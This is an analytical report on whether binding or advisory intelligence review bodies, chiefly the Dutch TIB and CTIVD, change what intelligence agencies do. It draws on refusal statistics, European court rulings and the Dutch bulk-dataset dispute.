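# Binding and advisory intelligence review bodies: what the evidence shows about their effect

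## What review bodies can order, and what would count as an effect

Intelligence agencies secretly gather information about threats to a state, often by methods that would be crimes if a private person used them, such as tapping phones, breaking into computers, planting microphones and copying traffic from internet cables. In democracies, an agency generally needs permission to use these methods. To request it, the agency describes whom or what it wants to collect information on, by which method, why, and for how long. A request may cover a single suspect or bulk collection, which gathers data about many people, most of whom are not and will not become subjects of an investigation.

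Who authorises targeted surveillance varies by country. In its 2023 survey *Surveillance by intelligence services*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that judges do so in 19 of the 27 member states. In Cyprus, Malta and Poland, the executive or the intelligence agency itself decides. In five states, including the Netherlands, a specialised expert body makes a binding decision.

This report covers expert review bodies, which are independent institutions outside the intelligence agencies that check whether intelligence work is lawful. They usually have access to the agencies' secrets. Prior review happens before an operation starts, and later review happens during or after it. A body has binding power when the agency or minister must comply with its decision unless a court or a new law changes the result. It has advisory power when they may lawfully decline to follow its opinion,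 finding or recommendation. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) recommends that member states make the decisions of their oversight bodies binding, which assumes that binding bodies achieve more. The Netherlands, France, Canada, Norway and Australia have enough bodies of both kinds to test that assumption.

### One wiretap, four questions

Suppose an agency suspects an engineer of passing designs to a foreign state. It asks its minister to approve a three-month tap on her phone, and the minister does. The country has a review body, and the statute calls its decisions "binding", but we can learn very little from that word about how a review could affect her.

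What a review body can order depends a good deal on when it acts. Under prior review, interception cannot begin until the body has decided. Under later review, an inspector may examine the file after a three-month wiretap has ended, and even a binding order can then deal only with the recordings.

When a review body misses its deadline, perhaps because it is short of staff, the effect depends on the law. Some laws bar a wiretap from starting without the body's approval, so delay protects the target. Others treat the body's opinion as given once the deadline passes, and the permission can go ahead. If a body reviews wiretaps only after they start, its failure to respond does not delay them.

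If the body refuses, somebody may still be able to overturn the refusal. That could be the minister with a second signature, a court on appeal, or parliament by changing the law. (The agency can also rewrite its request and try again, which overturns nothing but may end in much the same tap.)

If the body finds after six weeks that the tap is unlawful, it may be able to stop the tap but have no power over the recorded calls already in the agency's database. According to FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017), which the 2023 survey updates, a body that makes binding decisions on complaints should at least be able to end the surveillance, have the data destroyed and award compensation.

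"Binding" and "advisory" describe particular decisions better than they describe institutions, because one body can have both kinds of power. Denmark's Intelligence Oversight Board can order deletion when it handles a complaint, but in its routine inspections it can only recommend. According to *Brief overview of intelligence and security oversight bodies in certain countries*, compiled by the secretariat of Norway's review body, the EOS Committee, a Danish agency that declines a recommendation must put the matter to its minister. If the minister also declines, the government must notify a committee of parliament. The recommendation is still advisory, but the agency can't simply ignore it.

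For seven bodies in the five countries, that overview and the national statutes yield these answers:

| Body | When does it act? | What if it stays silent? | Who can overturn it? | Can it order deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIB, the Dutch Investigatory Powers Commission | Before, once the minister has given permission | The operation cannot start, urgent cases aside | The Council of State, on a minister's appeal under a 2024 law | No separate power; it rules on the permission |
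| CTIVD, the Dutch review committee | During and after | The operation continues | The Council of State, for binding decisions under the 2024 law; ministers may decline its advice | Yes, on complaints and in some matters under the 2024 law |
| CNCTR, the French commission on intelligence techniques | Before, during and after | The law treats the opinion as given and the prime minister may decide | The Council of State | No; it recommends, and can then go to the Council of State |
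| Intelligence Commissioner, Canada | Before, once the minister has authorized | The authorization does not take effect, emergencies aside | The Federal Court, on judicial review | No separate power; it rules on the authorization |
| NSIRA, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | During and after | Nothing changes | Ministers and agencies may decline its advice | No |
| EOS Committee, Norway | During and after | Nothing changes | Ministers and agencies may decline its advice | No |
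| Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Australia | During and after | Nothing changes | Ministers and agencies may decline its advice | No |

The French commission falls between binding and advisory. It gives the prime minister an opinion on each request. A 2021 reform, which followed a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, requires the commission to refer the case immediately to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, if the prime minister wants to go against a negative opinion. The court then decides, so a negative opinion can block an operation even though the commission doesn't order anything itself.

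### Four kinds of evidence

An effect, for present purposes, is something an agency did, stopped doing or erased because of the review body, and would not have done otherwise. Nobody can observe that directly. What the public record contains is four substitutes:

- Refusals measure how often the body disagrees with what the agency chose to ask for. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the body rejects or advises against in a period, and the final refusal rate is the share it still rejects after the agency has had the chance to amend and resubmit.
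- Accepted recommendations measure stated agreement. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that an agency says it agrees with, which differs from the share it carries out.
- Remedied breaches measure correction: somebody found an unlawful act, and the agency then deleted the data or stopped the practice.
- Court rulings measure whether the body's view of the law survives when somebody contests it before a judge.

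The two rates need the most careful interpretation, since a low refusal rate could mean either that the reviewer is lenient or that the agencies know the law well, which is the French commission's own explanation, according to FRA. Remedied breaches come closest to the definition of an effect, because there is a before and an after to compare, but the body must first find the breach.

### How far European law requires binding decisions

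The Netherlands, France and Norway, unlike Canada and Australia, are subject to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, including Article 8, which protects private life and correspondence, and Article 13, which gives anyone whose rights a state has violated the right to an effective remedy. In more than four decades of interpreting what these articles require of intelligence review bodies, the Court has never adopted a simple rule that those bodies must have the power to issue binding orders.

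Its starting point was the European Court of Human Rights' 1978 judgment in *Klass and Others v. Germany*. A German statute, the G 10, allowed secret interception and barred the courts from reviewing it. It gave that role to a parliamentary board and a G 10 Commission instead. The minister had to account to the commission every month for the measures he had ordered, and in practice he sought its consent first. If the commission declared a measure illegal or unnecessary, he had to end it immediately. The Court thought it desirable in principle for a judge to supervise interception, but it accepted the German arrangement because it considered both bodies independent and powerful enough to exercise "an effective and continuous control".

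The commission that passed the test thus had binding power, but the judgment did not make that power a condition of passing. In a passage of *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that FRA reproduces, the Court cited *Klass* for the more modest point that a supervisor's powers over the breaches it detects are "an important element" in assessing whether its supervision works.

The Council of Europe's *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006) describes how the Swedish secret services kept material on five people because of their political activities, among them a journalist who had written about Nazism and a prominent human rights activist. The Court found the continued storage disproportionate for four of the five. According to a summary by Lexploria, a legal database, the Court noted that the Records Board, which monitored the files, had no power to order them destroyed or to have their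 contents erased or corrected. The Court therefore did not consider the Board an effective remedy, and it found a violation of Article 13 as well as of Article 8.

In May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases about bulk interception on the same day. In one of them, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a large part of the problem was that no independent body authorised the interception at the start. The Court asked for "end-to-end safeguards", reasoning that the intrusion into privacy grows as the process progresses. National law must now also define how an independent body will supervise compliance and how independent review will work afterwards, as Neerhut and Hutson note in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally incompatible with human rights law*.

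The other judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), examined in much more detail what a supervisor must be able to order. In Sweden, a special court issues permits for signals intelligence, and a Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate supervises how the agency uses them. When the Inspectorate finds improper collection, it can issue a binding order to stop the collection or destroy the recordings. It can only recommend changes to the agency's practices, and Swedish law provides no way to enforce those recommendations. The applicant, a Stockholm foundation that litigates rights cases, argued that this seriously weakened the Inspectorate.

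The Court disagreed, based on the Inspectorate's record. The Inspectorate had carried out 102 inspections in eight years. Auditors found in 2015 that the agency took the Inspectorate's suggestions seriously and had followed its decisions in all but one case, which the agency referred to the government. When the Inspectorate proposed changes to the internal rules on destroying data in 2011, the agency made them the same year. The Court thus accepted a record of compliance in place of legal force. But the Inspectorate already had the power to stop collection and have material destroyed, so the Court's reasoning does not establish that a supervisor with only advisory powers would be enough.

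The European Court of Human Rights was stricter about complaints. Anyone could ask the Inspectorate to check whether the agency had intercepted their communications, but the only reply they got was that a check had taken place. The Inspectorate would also have been reviewing its own work, because it gave the agency access to the cables and supervised the searches. The Court wanted an independent body, a process in which both sides can argue as far as secrecy permits, and "reasoned and legally binding decisions". It observed that Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal shows this is possible. Sweden lost the case on this point and two others. It reformed its law in 2024, and the committee of governments supervising the judgment closed the case in June 2025, according to a Council of Europe notice, *Sweden* (2025).

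For bulk interception, the case law therefore requires a body with binding power at two points, when the agency seeks authorisation and when a person complains. Between those points, the Court weighs the regime as a whole and treats binding power as one strength among several. According to FRA, the Court in *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), a case on access to stored communications data, also faulted a parliamentary committee for lacking the power to order the destruction of data in a concrete case. Norway's EOS Committee cannot instruct an agency even after upholding a complaint, so it would have trouble meeting the complaints standard by itself.

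### How common binding remedies are

In its first count, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that 16 member states had expert bodies in 2017. Twelve gave those bodies power to deal with complaints, and only seven let them issue binding decisions: Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

That figure is out of date, and the 2023 update has no exact equivalent. The update counts 15 member states in which some remedial body can bind an agency, but this includes data protection authorities and other institutions as well as expert bodies. The comparable number in 2017 was 18, so binding remedies have become rarer. Britain's departure from the EU accounts for one of the three lost. Data protection reform probably accounts for much of the rest, since several states used new legislation to remove national security from their data protection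 authorities' remit. Finland moved the other way in 2019, creating an Intelligence Ombudsman who can order unlawful surveillance to stop and can suspend a court-authorised technique until the court reconsiders it.

Legal force also matters less than the count suggests if the body cannot see what it is ruling on. FRA warned in 2017 that a power to bind may be "greatly limited" without independence and full access to classified information. A more basic limit is that review bodies receive few complaints, even though this is where European law insists most firmly on binding decisions. The Dutch CTIVD handled 23 in 2021, and the French commission received 48. Belgium's committee received 72, but rejected 23 as manifestly ill-founded and another 28 because they fell outside its competence. People do not complain about interception they don't know about. Swedish law provided for telling people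 when the agency had used search terms directly related to them, but because of secrecy the agency had never done so by the time of the 2021 judgment.

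## The Dutch TIB: what happens after a binding refusal

Unlike a complaints procedure, prior review does not depend on the target knowing about the surveillance. The Netherlands has had binding prior review since 2018, under its Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017. A three-member commission, the TIB, rules on requests to use the agencies' most intrusive methods, including phone taps, hacking, hidden microphones and searches of homes. Two members have broad judicial experience and one is a technical expert. They ruled on 4,615 requests in 2025, about 89 a week.

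### From the agency's request to the ruling

The Dutch have a civilian intelligence agency, the AIVD, under the interior minister, and a military one, the MIVD, under the defence minister. Suppose the AIVD wants to tap the phone of the engineer suspected of passing designs to a foreign state. It asks the interior minister first. If the minister says no, that is the end of it, and the TIB never sees the request. (The TIB's refusal rate therefore leaves out whatever the ministers stop themselves.) If the minister says yes, the TIB checks that permission against five tests, which the TIB lists in its annual report for 2025:

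- Necessity: the agency must need to use the method.
- Proportionality: the harm must not be out of proportion to the purpose.
- Least intrusive means: the agency must choose the lightest method that can achieve the purpose.
- Targeting: the agency must aim the method as narrowly as possible.
- Formal requirements: the request must contain everything the 2017 act demands, such as what the method produced if the agency already used it within the past year.

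To tap the engineer's phone, the AIVD would have to show grounds for a serious suspicion that she endangers national security. If her husband also uses the phone, the request has to mention him, because his privacy counts in the proportionality test.

The TIB's report for 2024 partly shows how it applies the tests. When the agencies want to investigate extremists, neither disagreement with government policy nor holding or spreading an ideology is enough to establish a danger. In investigations of criminal networks, the police may already be looking at the same people. The AIVD can then get the police's information through its ordinary powers, which makes its own tap harder to justify.

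A refusal by the TIB is formally a ruling that the minister gave permission unlawfully. The permission then lapses automatically, as the interior and defence ministers confirmed in the parliamentary home affairs committee's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a record of written questions and answers. For most investigations, neither the minister nor the agency can appeal. The agency can change the request, get the minister's permission again and go back to the TIB.

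In about 96% of cases, the TIB decides within a week of the minister's permission. If something is unclear, it can ask the agency for more information or a presentation, and the operation has to wait. It can also approve a request and attach remarks, for example about what it will want to see in a renewal.

The 4,615 requests include renewals. Permission usually lasts three months, after which the agency has to go through the whole procedure again, and some operations are renewed every three months for years. A tap that runs all year can therefore account for about four of the requests, and a refusal sometimes ends an operation that the TIB has already approved several times.

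### When collection starts first

If an operation can't wait for the ordinary procedure, the minister can give permission orally and the agency can start at once. The agency must then submit the request in writing "without delay", first to the minister and then to the TIB, which therefore reviews an operation that is already running. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the agency must immediately destroy everything it has collected.

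An agency could abuse this procedure to avoid prior review, so the TIB applies a seven-day limit. The period runs from when the agency learns of the situation that makes the method necessary to when it has to start using the method. If this period is longer than seven days, the agency had time for the ordinary procedure, and the TIB will in principle rule that it used the urgent one unlawfully.

In July 2024 the TIB and the CTIVD, which reviews operations afterwards, complained to the interior minister about late written requests. In more than half of the AIVD's urgent cases, the written request had taken over ten days to reach the minister, and the TIB could rule only after that. The AIVD explained in a note that the requesting team puts its people on the operation rather than on the writing, and that the text needs extra legal care because an unfavourable ruling could mean destroying the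 results. The threat of destruction, a safeguard meant to protect people, therefore helped prolong the period without review. Within half a year the share of urgent requests that took more than ten days fell from 58% to 40%, and the TIB reports that in 2025 most arrived as quickly as possible.

The share of requests made under the urgent procedure has also fallen, from 5.7% in 2023 (193 requests) to 4.5% in 2024 (199) and 2.9% in 2025 (about 134). The TIB's 2025 report gives 4.8% for 2024, but 199 out of 4,445 is 4.5%. The TIB found that the agencies had wrongly invoked urgency seven times in 2023, 14 times in 2024 and four times in 2025.

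Those findings usually have no consequences. If the operation itself is lawful, the TIB normally just records that the agency should have used the ordinary procedure, as it did in all four cases in 2025. It went further once in 2024. After the TIB found a legal defect in an AIVD request and asked questions about it, the AIVD withdrew the request. Much later, the AIVD refiled it as urgent, with an explanation that did not fit what the TIB already knew. The TIB ruled the use of the urgent procedure unlawful, and the AIVD had to destroy what it had collected. This case comes closest to a remedied breach in the two annual reports.

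### From 206 refusals to 60

The TIB's two latest annual reports give comparable counts from 2022 onwards:

| Year | Requests reviewed | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,902 | 67 | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 3,383 | 148 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 4,445 | 159 | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 4,615 | 206 | 4.5% |

Requests grew by 59% over these years and refusals tripled. The refusal rate fluctuated without a clear trend, and the TIB could not readily explain the drop in 2024.

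In nearly 70% of the cases refused in 2025, the agency later submitted an amended request that the TIB approved. Sixty requests, or 1.3% of all requests, stayed refused, either because the agency never resubmitted them or because the TIB turned them down more than once. The TIB writes that about once a week the agencies want to do something that it considers unlawful even after changes. The 2024 report has no equivalent figure, so we cannot tell whether final refusals are rising too.

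The TIB attributes part of the 2025 increase to carelessness. It considered just over 25% of the AIVD's refusals avoidable, and about 15% of the MIVD's. In these cases the agency had left out information, described a method's intrusiveness incompletely, failed to mention another user of a device, or skipped one of the legal criteria. The TIB partly blames policy choices, mainly at the AIVD, that reduced internal legal checks. Such refusals are better evidence of how the AIVD drafted its requests than of what it wanted to do.

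Other refusals concerned the operation itself. More than half of all refusals in 2025 involved proportionality. Poor targeting was the next most common ground, followed by lack of necessity. One refusal can rest on several grounds.

One was surveillance of non-targets, people or companies whom nobody suspects of being a threat but who may lead the agency to someone who is. The engineer's brother might be one if he has done nothing wrong but speaks to her every day. The TIB accepts such operations in some circumstances, though "certainly not" on the scale the agencies would like. It applies a stricter proportionality test to them, and some requests did not meet it.

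The TIB also refused several strategic operations, in which an agency works towards a position from which it can later collect bulk data. These operations could intrude on the personal data of many people, and the TIB wanted a specific justification for the intrusion. It has put further details in a secret annex for parliament's intelligence committee.

Among the 60 requests that stayed refused, the AIVD's were more often first requests in investigations of criminal networks. The TIB had been concerned about these investigations since at least 2024, when it warned that they were expanding and that national security work risked becoming mixed up with ordinary policing. It holds that an agency must explain why the person's activities endanger national security, and that pointing to a crime is not enough. The MIVD's refused requests were more often renewals in classic intelligence work, so at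 least some of those refusals probably ended operations that were already running.

### What an amended request proves

Two cases can both count as a refusal followed by approval even though the refusals had different effects. For example, the AIVD might ask to tap an engineer's phone without mentioning her husband. After a refusal, it adds a paragraph about him and gets approval for the same tap. The husband's interests have received some consideration, but the AIVD hears exactly what it would have heard anyway. In another case, it might ask to tap ten people around the engineer and, after a refusal, get approval to tap only three. That refusal spares seven people from being tapped.

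The TIB mentions narrower use, meaning use in fewer cases, as an example of what agencies change, but does not report how often that happens. Refusals for carelessness made up about a quarter of the total at most, while nearly 70% of all refusals ended in approval. So even if the agencies repaired every careless request, at least around two in five refusals must have had a more serious cause and still led to approval later. Better drafting may explain some of those as well. In 2024, for instance, the agencies won approval for several requests after improving a weak argument on proportionality.

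An amended request proves that the minister's first permission lapsed, that the agency had to put in writing something it had left out or change its plan, and that, unless the operation was urgent or already running, nobody collected anything in the meantime. The agency may still have ended up watching just as many people and collecting just as much data.

The 60 final refusals are better evidence of protection, since the agencies did not get permission for those requests in any form. But some of the agencies' decisions not to try again may have had little to do with the TIB, for example if an opportunity had passed or a target had left the country. An agency that is finally refused one method can also look for another way to investigate the same person.

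### The first appeal

Nobody could challenge the TIB's rulings in court during its first six years. A committee that evaluated the 2017 act called this a design flaw, according to a letter to parliament by the Minister of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2025). If the TIB and an agency disagreed about what the law meant, the TIB's reading prevailed. The minister gives the example of investigations into criminal networks, where the two can disagree about whether someone is still a danger to national security.

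A temporary law that took effect on 1 July 2024 lets the minister appeal TIB rulings. It covers only investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, chiefly Russia and China. Appeals go to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, which can annul a ruling wholly or partly, replace it with its own decision or order interim measures. The law also replaced some of the TIB's prior review with binding supervision by the CTIVD. For example, an agency can add a target's new phone number or server to a running operation without filing a new request.

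The agencies have made little use of the law. In 2025 they submitted 70 requests under it to the TIB, 1.5% of the total. These figures exclude requests for real-time traffic data, which must also go to the TIB under the law. The TIB refused three of the 70, all from the MIVD, and the defence minister appealed against one of those refusals.

The case was about a form of bulk interception that does not use cables. On 9 May 2025 the Council of State annulled the TIB's refusal. According to the TIB's summary of the judgment, it emerged during the proceedings that the TIB had misunderstood what the minister intended the permission to cover and how the MIVD was meant to reduce the data. The TIB's conclusions on proportionality and targeting therefore had no factual basis, and the court told it to rule again in light of the judgment.

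The TIB lost on fairly narrow grounds. The court corrected a misunderstanding about the facts, which could have come from an unclear request as easily as from a careless reading. It did not approve the interception itself, and nothing in the summary suggests that it found the TIB's standard of proportionality too strict. The narrow grounds may not matter much to the MIVD, since the refusal would have stood without an appeal. A single appeal also cannot show how often courts would agree with the TIB's view of the law.

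The defence minister did not contest the other two refusals. In one case the MIVD had not explained why the temporary law applied. The TIB therefore judged the request under the 2017 act, which did not allow the planned method. The other request, for a hacking operation, did not describe specific technical risks. The TIB knew of risks the MIVD could have described, and it ruled that without that description neither the minister nor the TIB could properly judge whether the operation was proportionate.

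### Refused under one law, approved under another

In 2025 one of the agencies asked to renew an operation that had been running for years, this time under the temporary law. The TIB expected to have to refuse. A refusal could have interrupted the operation while an appeal was pending, so the TIB suggested that the agency also submit the renewal under the 2017 act. The agency did so, and the TIB approved that request immediately. It refused the request under the temporary law, and the operation continued.

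One can read this as the system working well. The operation had to comply with the older act, which gives the agencies less freedom in several respects, and no court had to decide which law applied. A refusal over a point about the new law would have been a poor reason to lose years of intelligence.

It is still strange for a review body to advise an agency on how to get permission and then rule on the result, as the TIB did. In a letter to parliament, the TIB (2025) went further than in its annual report and said that it had "urged" the agencies to file under the 2017 act. Its stated reason was national security in the current geopolitical climate. But the letter also describes the heavy burden that even an expected appeal placed on its small staff, so the right of appeal may have given the TIB its own reason to avoid a confrontation. The case also shows how little we can learn from a count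 of refusals, since this refusal did not stop anything.

### Complaints about delay

*Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (Rijkaart and Brekelmans, 19 December 2025) is the ministers' early evaluation of the temporary law, written for parliament. Their main complaint about the TIB was that it was too slow. In a few cases it had taken more than four weeks to rule, which they called disproportionately long for a law meant to make the agencies faster and more agile. They proposed a statutory deadline.

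The TIB accepts that this delay occurred in a limited number of operations and says its other reviews took no longer than before. It attributes the delay to the temporary law, which raised new legal questions and introduced a right of appeal that changed what a ruling has to contain. The TIB could previously just tell an agency what was wrong, but it now writes out every element of its assessment, even the unproblematic ones, in case the matter goes to court. If that is right, the remedy that the agencies' supporters got for the TIB's rigidity also slowed some reviews.

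Neither the temporary law nor the 2017 act sets a deadline for the TIB's rulings, though the 2017 act says it must rule as soon as possible. In April 2026 the ministers told parliament that the agencies were testing whether a deadline was practicable and were in discussion with the TIB, which also saw disadvantages. Members of the Green Left–Labour group had asked how the ministers would prevent time pressure from leading to badly reasoned rulings. The effect of a deadline would depend largely on whether an ordinary operation could start if the TIB had not ruled in time. At present it cannot start without a ruling.

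The two sides also disagree about what the agencies gained. The ministers wrote, based on interviews inside the agencies, that the temporary law had made the agencies faster and improved their insight into hostile states. The TIB looked at renewal requests, which must state what the previous period produced, and saw no significant extra results from hacking operations under the law. The ministers' evidence is weak because it comes from people who wanted the new powers. The TIB's evidence is also limited, because the TIB sees only what the agencies write down for it and has only a handful of renewals to examine.

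Both agree that it is too early for a verdict, mostly because the agencies could not use the whole law. The CTIVD lacked secure office space and staff, and was ready to supervise nearly all of the law only from 1 October 2025. Before that, the TIB would review requests only if the CTIVD could supervise the resulting operations. This delayed the use of some of the agencies' new powers for more than a year, but the refusal rate does not reflect the delay because it involved no refusals.

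The CTIVD had issued no binding ruling of unlawfulness under the law by December 2025. In a letter attached to the evaluation, it said that lighter interventions had worked and that the possibility of a binding ruling gave them force. The ministers later described its conversations with the agencies more modestly, as answers to requests for clarification. The public record doesn't show whether the possibility of a ruling influenced the agencies or whether there was little that would have warranted one.

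### One supervisor from 2028

The government is now rewriting the whole 2017 act and plans to allow appeals against all of the TIB's rulings. After a debate in May 2025, parliament asked the government to look into allowing these appeals sooner. The interior minister agreed there was an operational need but refused to introduce a separate bill, because the extra work would delay the larger reform.

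The review bodies will change as well. According to the Interior Ministry's Directorate-General for Public Administration and the Democratic Rule of Law (2025), the government discussed three options with parliament: giving prior review to a district court, merging the TIB and the CTIVD, or keeping the arrangement in the temporary law. The TIB and the CTIVD both want a merger, and the TIB's 2025 report suggests the government has chosen one. The two bodies argue that a single body with binding powers could interpret the law consistently and follow an operation from the first request to the deletion of the data, intervening wherever that would do most good.

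Combining approval and inspection in one body can weaken independence, because an inspector who finds something wrong with an operation may have to criticise a colleague who approved it. Adding complaint handling makes the problem worse, and that combination was part of the reason Sweden lost at the European Court of Human Rights. The TIB and the CTIVD acknowledge the risk of bias or conflicting interests, and point to foreign supervisors that are organised to limit it. The government has asked the Council of State for advice on where complaints should go.

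As of April 2026, the ministers planned to publish a draft bill for consultation that year, send it to parliament in the first half of 2027 and have the new act in force by 1 July 2028. The temporary law expires on that date. If the new act is late and parliament does not extend the temporary law, the right of appeal against the TIB and the CTIVD's new binding powers will lapse.

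## The Dutch bulk datasets: one dispute, first advised on and then ruled on

The CTIVD had some binding power well before the temporary law. Since 2018 its complaints department has been able to order the AIVD and the MIVD to destroy data. Its oversight department, which starts its own investigations, could only make recommendations. Between 2019 and 2022 both departments looked at the long storage of bulk datasets obtained by hacking, and both found it unlawful. The ministers declined the oversight department's recommendation but carried out the complaints department's order. This is about as close as intelligence oversight gets to a controlled comparison, although the type of power was not the only thing that changed between the two findings.

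### How hacked data outlived its deadline

The contents of the disputed datasets are secret, but a bulk dataset could be, for example, a customer file with two million names that the AIVD copied by hacking a foreign phone company. An investigator may look up one number this month to find out whose it is, and a different number next year. Nobody can tell in advance which of the other entries will ever be useful.

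The 2017 act made no exception for such files. The agencies had to assess the relevance of all hacked data as soon as possible. They had to destroy any data they had not found relevant after a year, or after 18 months with an extension. They could keep data they had declared relevant with no fixed end date.

The CTIVD's *Toezichtsrapport over het verzamelen van bulkdatasets met de hackbevoegdheid* (2020), which the oversight department adopted on 19 August 2020, reports that the agencies destroyed some datasets completely as the deadline approached. From others they destroyed at most a part, such as data from countries that no current investigation needed. They declared some datasets relevant as a whole, and under their policy this also covered data that a running operation would add later. The CTIVD called this an artifice for extending the storage period, because most of the data in these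 sets was plainly irrelevant.

It had already judged the practice unlawful in a progress report in December 2019, a month after the final deadline for these datasets. It did not ask the agencies to destroy anything then. It accepted that the datasets were valuable and that the deadline was hardly workable for bulk data, and it wanted to prompt the ministers to find a solution. When they had not found one by August 2020, it recommended that the datasets be destroyed immediately.

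### The ministers decline

The ministers replied on 22 September 2020. According to the Dutch government's *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2020), they accepted every recommendation in this report and in a companion report on airline passenger data, except those to destroy bulk datasets. They argued that "relevance" was an open standard, new in the 2017 act, and that the agencies had applied it lawfully. They also considered destruction irresponsible because bulk data obtained by hacking had helped the agencies in cases such as locating Dutch people who had travelled to Islamic State territory and identifying people involved in nerve gas attacks in Syria.

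The CTIVD's advice still had some effect on how the agencies handled their data, although it could not make them give up datasets they wanted to keep. The CTIVD had found two unlawful practices in the handling of passenger data, and the ministers reported that the agencies had stopped both. The ministers also introduced interim rules for bulk datasets, which took effect in November 2020. These rules set stricter conditions for access to datasets that intruded more on privacy and required the agencies to reconsider more often whether to keep them.

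### A complaint about ignored advice

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, complained to the CTIVD on 7 July 2021 that the ministers had not followed the recommendation. Because the CTIVD had published its findings, Bits of Freedom could object to the storage without knowing whose data the agencies held.

The dispute originally concerned nine datasets. The agencies destroyed four before the decision because they no longer had a reason to keep them. On 15 June 2022 the complaints department upheld the complaint and ordered the agencies to destroy the other five (CTIVD, *Beslissing klacht Bits of Freedom over het handelen van de AIVD*, 2022).

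In a press release, the CTIVD (2022) said that the agencies had kept all five datasets beyond the statutory 18 months, and that the interim rules did not make this lawful. The agencies had also been careless in the periodic reassessments those rules required. The complaints department could make the second criticism because it judges whether the agencies behaved properly as well as lawfully. It found that they had shared nothing from the five datasets with foreign countries since the 2020 report. Addie Stehouwer, who chaired the department, told DutchNews.nl (*Security services ordered to destroy bulk data gleaned in hacks*, 2022) that the stored data included information the agencies "know will never be relevant".

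The public knows little about what the agencies had to destroy. The ministers said only that the datasets were used in investigations of foreign threats. Bits of Freedom said millions of people were affected. Its account, *Hooray! Bits of Freedom freed the data of millions of people* (EDRi, 2022), adds that the department had never used its binding authority in the four years since receiving it.

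The same day, the ministers wrote in the Dutch government's *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2022) that the decision was binding under the 2017 act, so they would carry it out immediately. They did not say that they had changed their minds about the legality of the storage or that the five datasets had lost their value.

### What proves the deletion

The best public evidence that the agencies complied is the CTIVD's letter of 3 November, *De klacht van Bits of Freedom over het handelen van de AIVD* (2022). The agencies had separated out the data on people and organisations under investigation and destroyed the rest, the great majority, well before the deadline. On 30 September, the ministers had sent the complaints department a detailed description of the method and the percentage of the data that remained. The department considered the process careful and closed the case.

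The method is a state secret, and the letter does not give the percentage. It also does not mention an inspection of the agencies' systems after the destruction, although the CTIVD has direct access to those systems. An outsider therefore has to rely on the department's acceptance of what the ministers told it. That acceptance is still much better evidence than a minister's promise to follow a recommendation, because the department had discussed the method with the agencies and knew how much data was left.

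The agencies did not have to undo earlier processing, so they could keep intelligence they had already extracted from the datasets. For example, if an analyst had looked up a number in 2020 and put the owner's name in a file, the order did not require the agency to remove it.

### Was it the binding power?

The two attempts compare as follows:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Oversight | Complaints |
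| Datasets | Nine | Five of the same nine |
| Finding | Unlawful assessment of relevance | The same, plus careless reassessment |
| Legal force | Recommendation | Binding order |
| Ministers' response | Declined to destroy the datasets | Carried out the order immediately |

Kajsa Ollongren signed both letters, the first as interior minister and the second as defence minister, so a change of ministers is a weak explanation for the different outcome.

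The 21 months between the two letters matter more. The agencies gave up four of the nine datasets in that time without an order, and they might eventually have given up the rest. The interim rules may have helped, since they made the agencies reconsider each dataset periodically, in which case the CTIVD's advice deserves part of the credit for the four. But the agencies still had the other five on the day of the ruling. The passage of time may have made those five less important to keep, but it does not explain why the agencies destroyed them when they did.

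Publicity does not explain the ministers' compliance well either. The 2020 report was public, and the ministers refused to follow it even though they had to defend their refusal to parliament. The complaint brought new attention, and some pressure may have built up before the ruling. But the ministers said they were complying because the ruling was legally binding, and they announced this on the day it came out, before public reaction to it could have had much influence.

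The law had not become clearer, since the provision on the 18 months was unchanged. In January 2021 the committee that evaluated the 2017 act had recommended a new regime for bulk data. This confirmed that the existing rules worked badly, but it did not permit the agencies to ignore them. The ministers and the CTIVD disagreed about how to read the old provision, and the binding ruling settled the matter without anyone having to persuade the ministers.

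The prospect of a new law could have made compliance easier, though. When the ministers accepted the ruling, a bill with new rules on bulk datasets was already before the Council of State for advice. Losing five datasets is easier to accept if you expect to keep later ones for longer. Without the bill, the ministers would still have had to comply, but they might have tried harder to change the law quickly.

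The binding power depended on a complainant. The oversight department could not turn its own recommendation into an order, so somebody outside the CTIVD had to notice that the ministers had declined the advice and file a complaint. Although the published advice had failed by itself, destroying the datasets required it, along with an organisation willing to use it and a department with the power to issue binding decisions.

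A later dispute suggests what might have happened without an order. According to the CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), its oversight department told the heads of the agencies in December 2023 that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with private companies had no legal basis and were unlawful. It told the ministers in April 2024, and they disagreed with its view of the law, as their predecessors had in 2020. The CTIVD then wrote to parliament about the matter in February 2025. By the end of that year the agencies were drafting policy rules for the partnerships, which they had promised for early 2026, but the annual report gives no indication that they had stopped any of the partnerships. After two years of advice and some publicity, the result was a promise of better rules, much like the ministers' first response on bulk datasets.

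The ministers often follow the CTIVD's advice, and they called their 2020 refusal highly exceptional. The AIVD also tightened its working methods after the CTIVD and the TIB warned about investigations of criminal networks. Binding power seems to matter most when the ministers dispute the law and the agencies would lose something they value.

Binding power doesn't guarantee compliance either. The CTIVD's 2020 report also found that in three of the 16 hacking operations it examined, the AIVD had collected data after the TIB had refused permission. The ministers blamed administrative errors during the transition to the 2017 act. The AIVD discovered the errors itself and destroyed the data.

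### The new rules on how long to keep data

The temporary law of 1 July 2024 let the CTIVD's oversight department make binding decisions on the question on which the ministers had rejected its advice. The law's rules on bulk datasets apply to all of the agencies' investigations, unlike its special rules for cyber operations.

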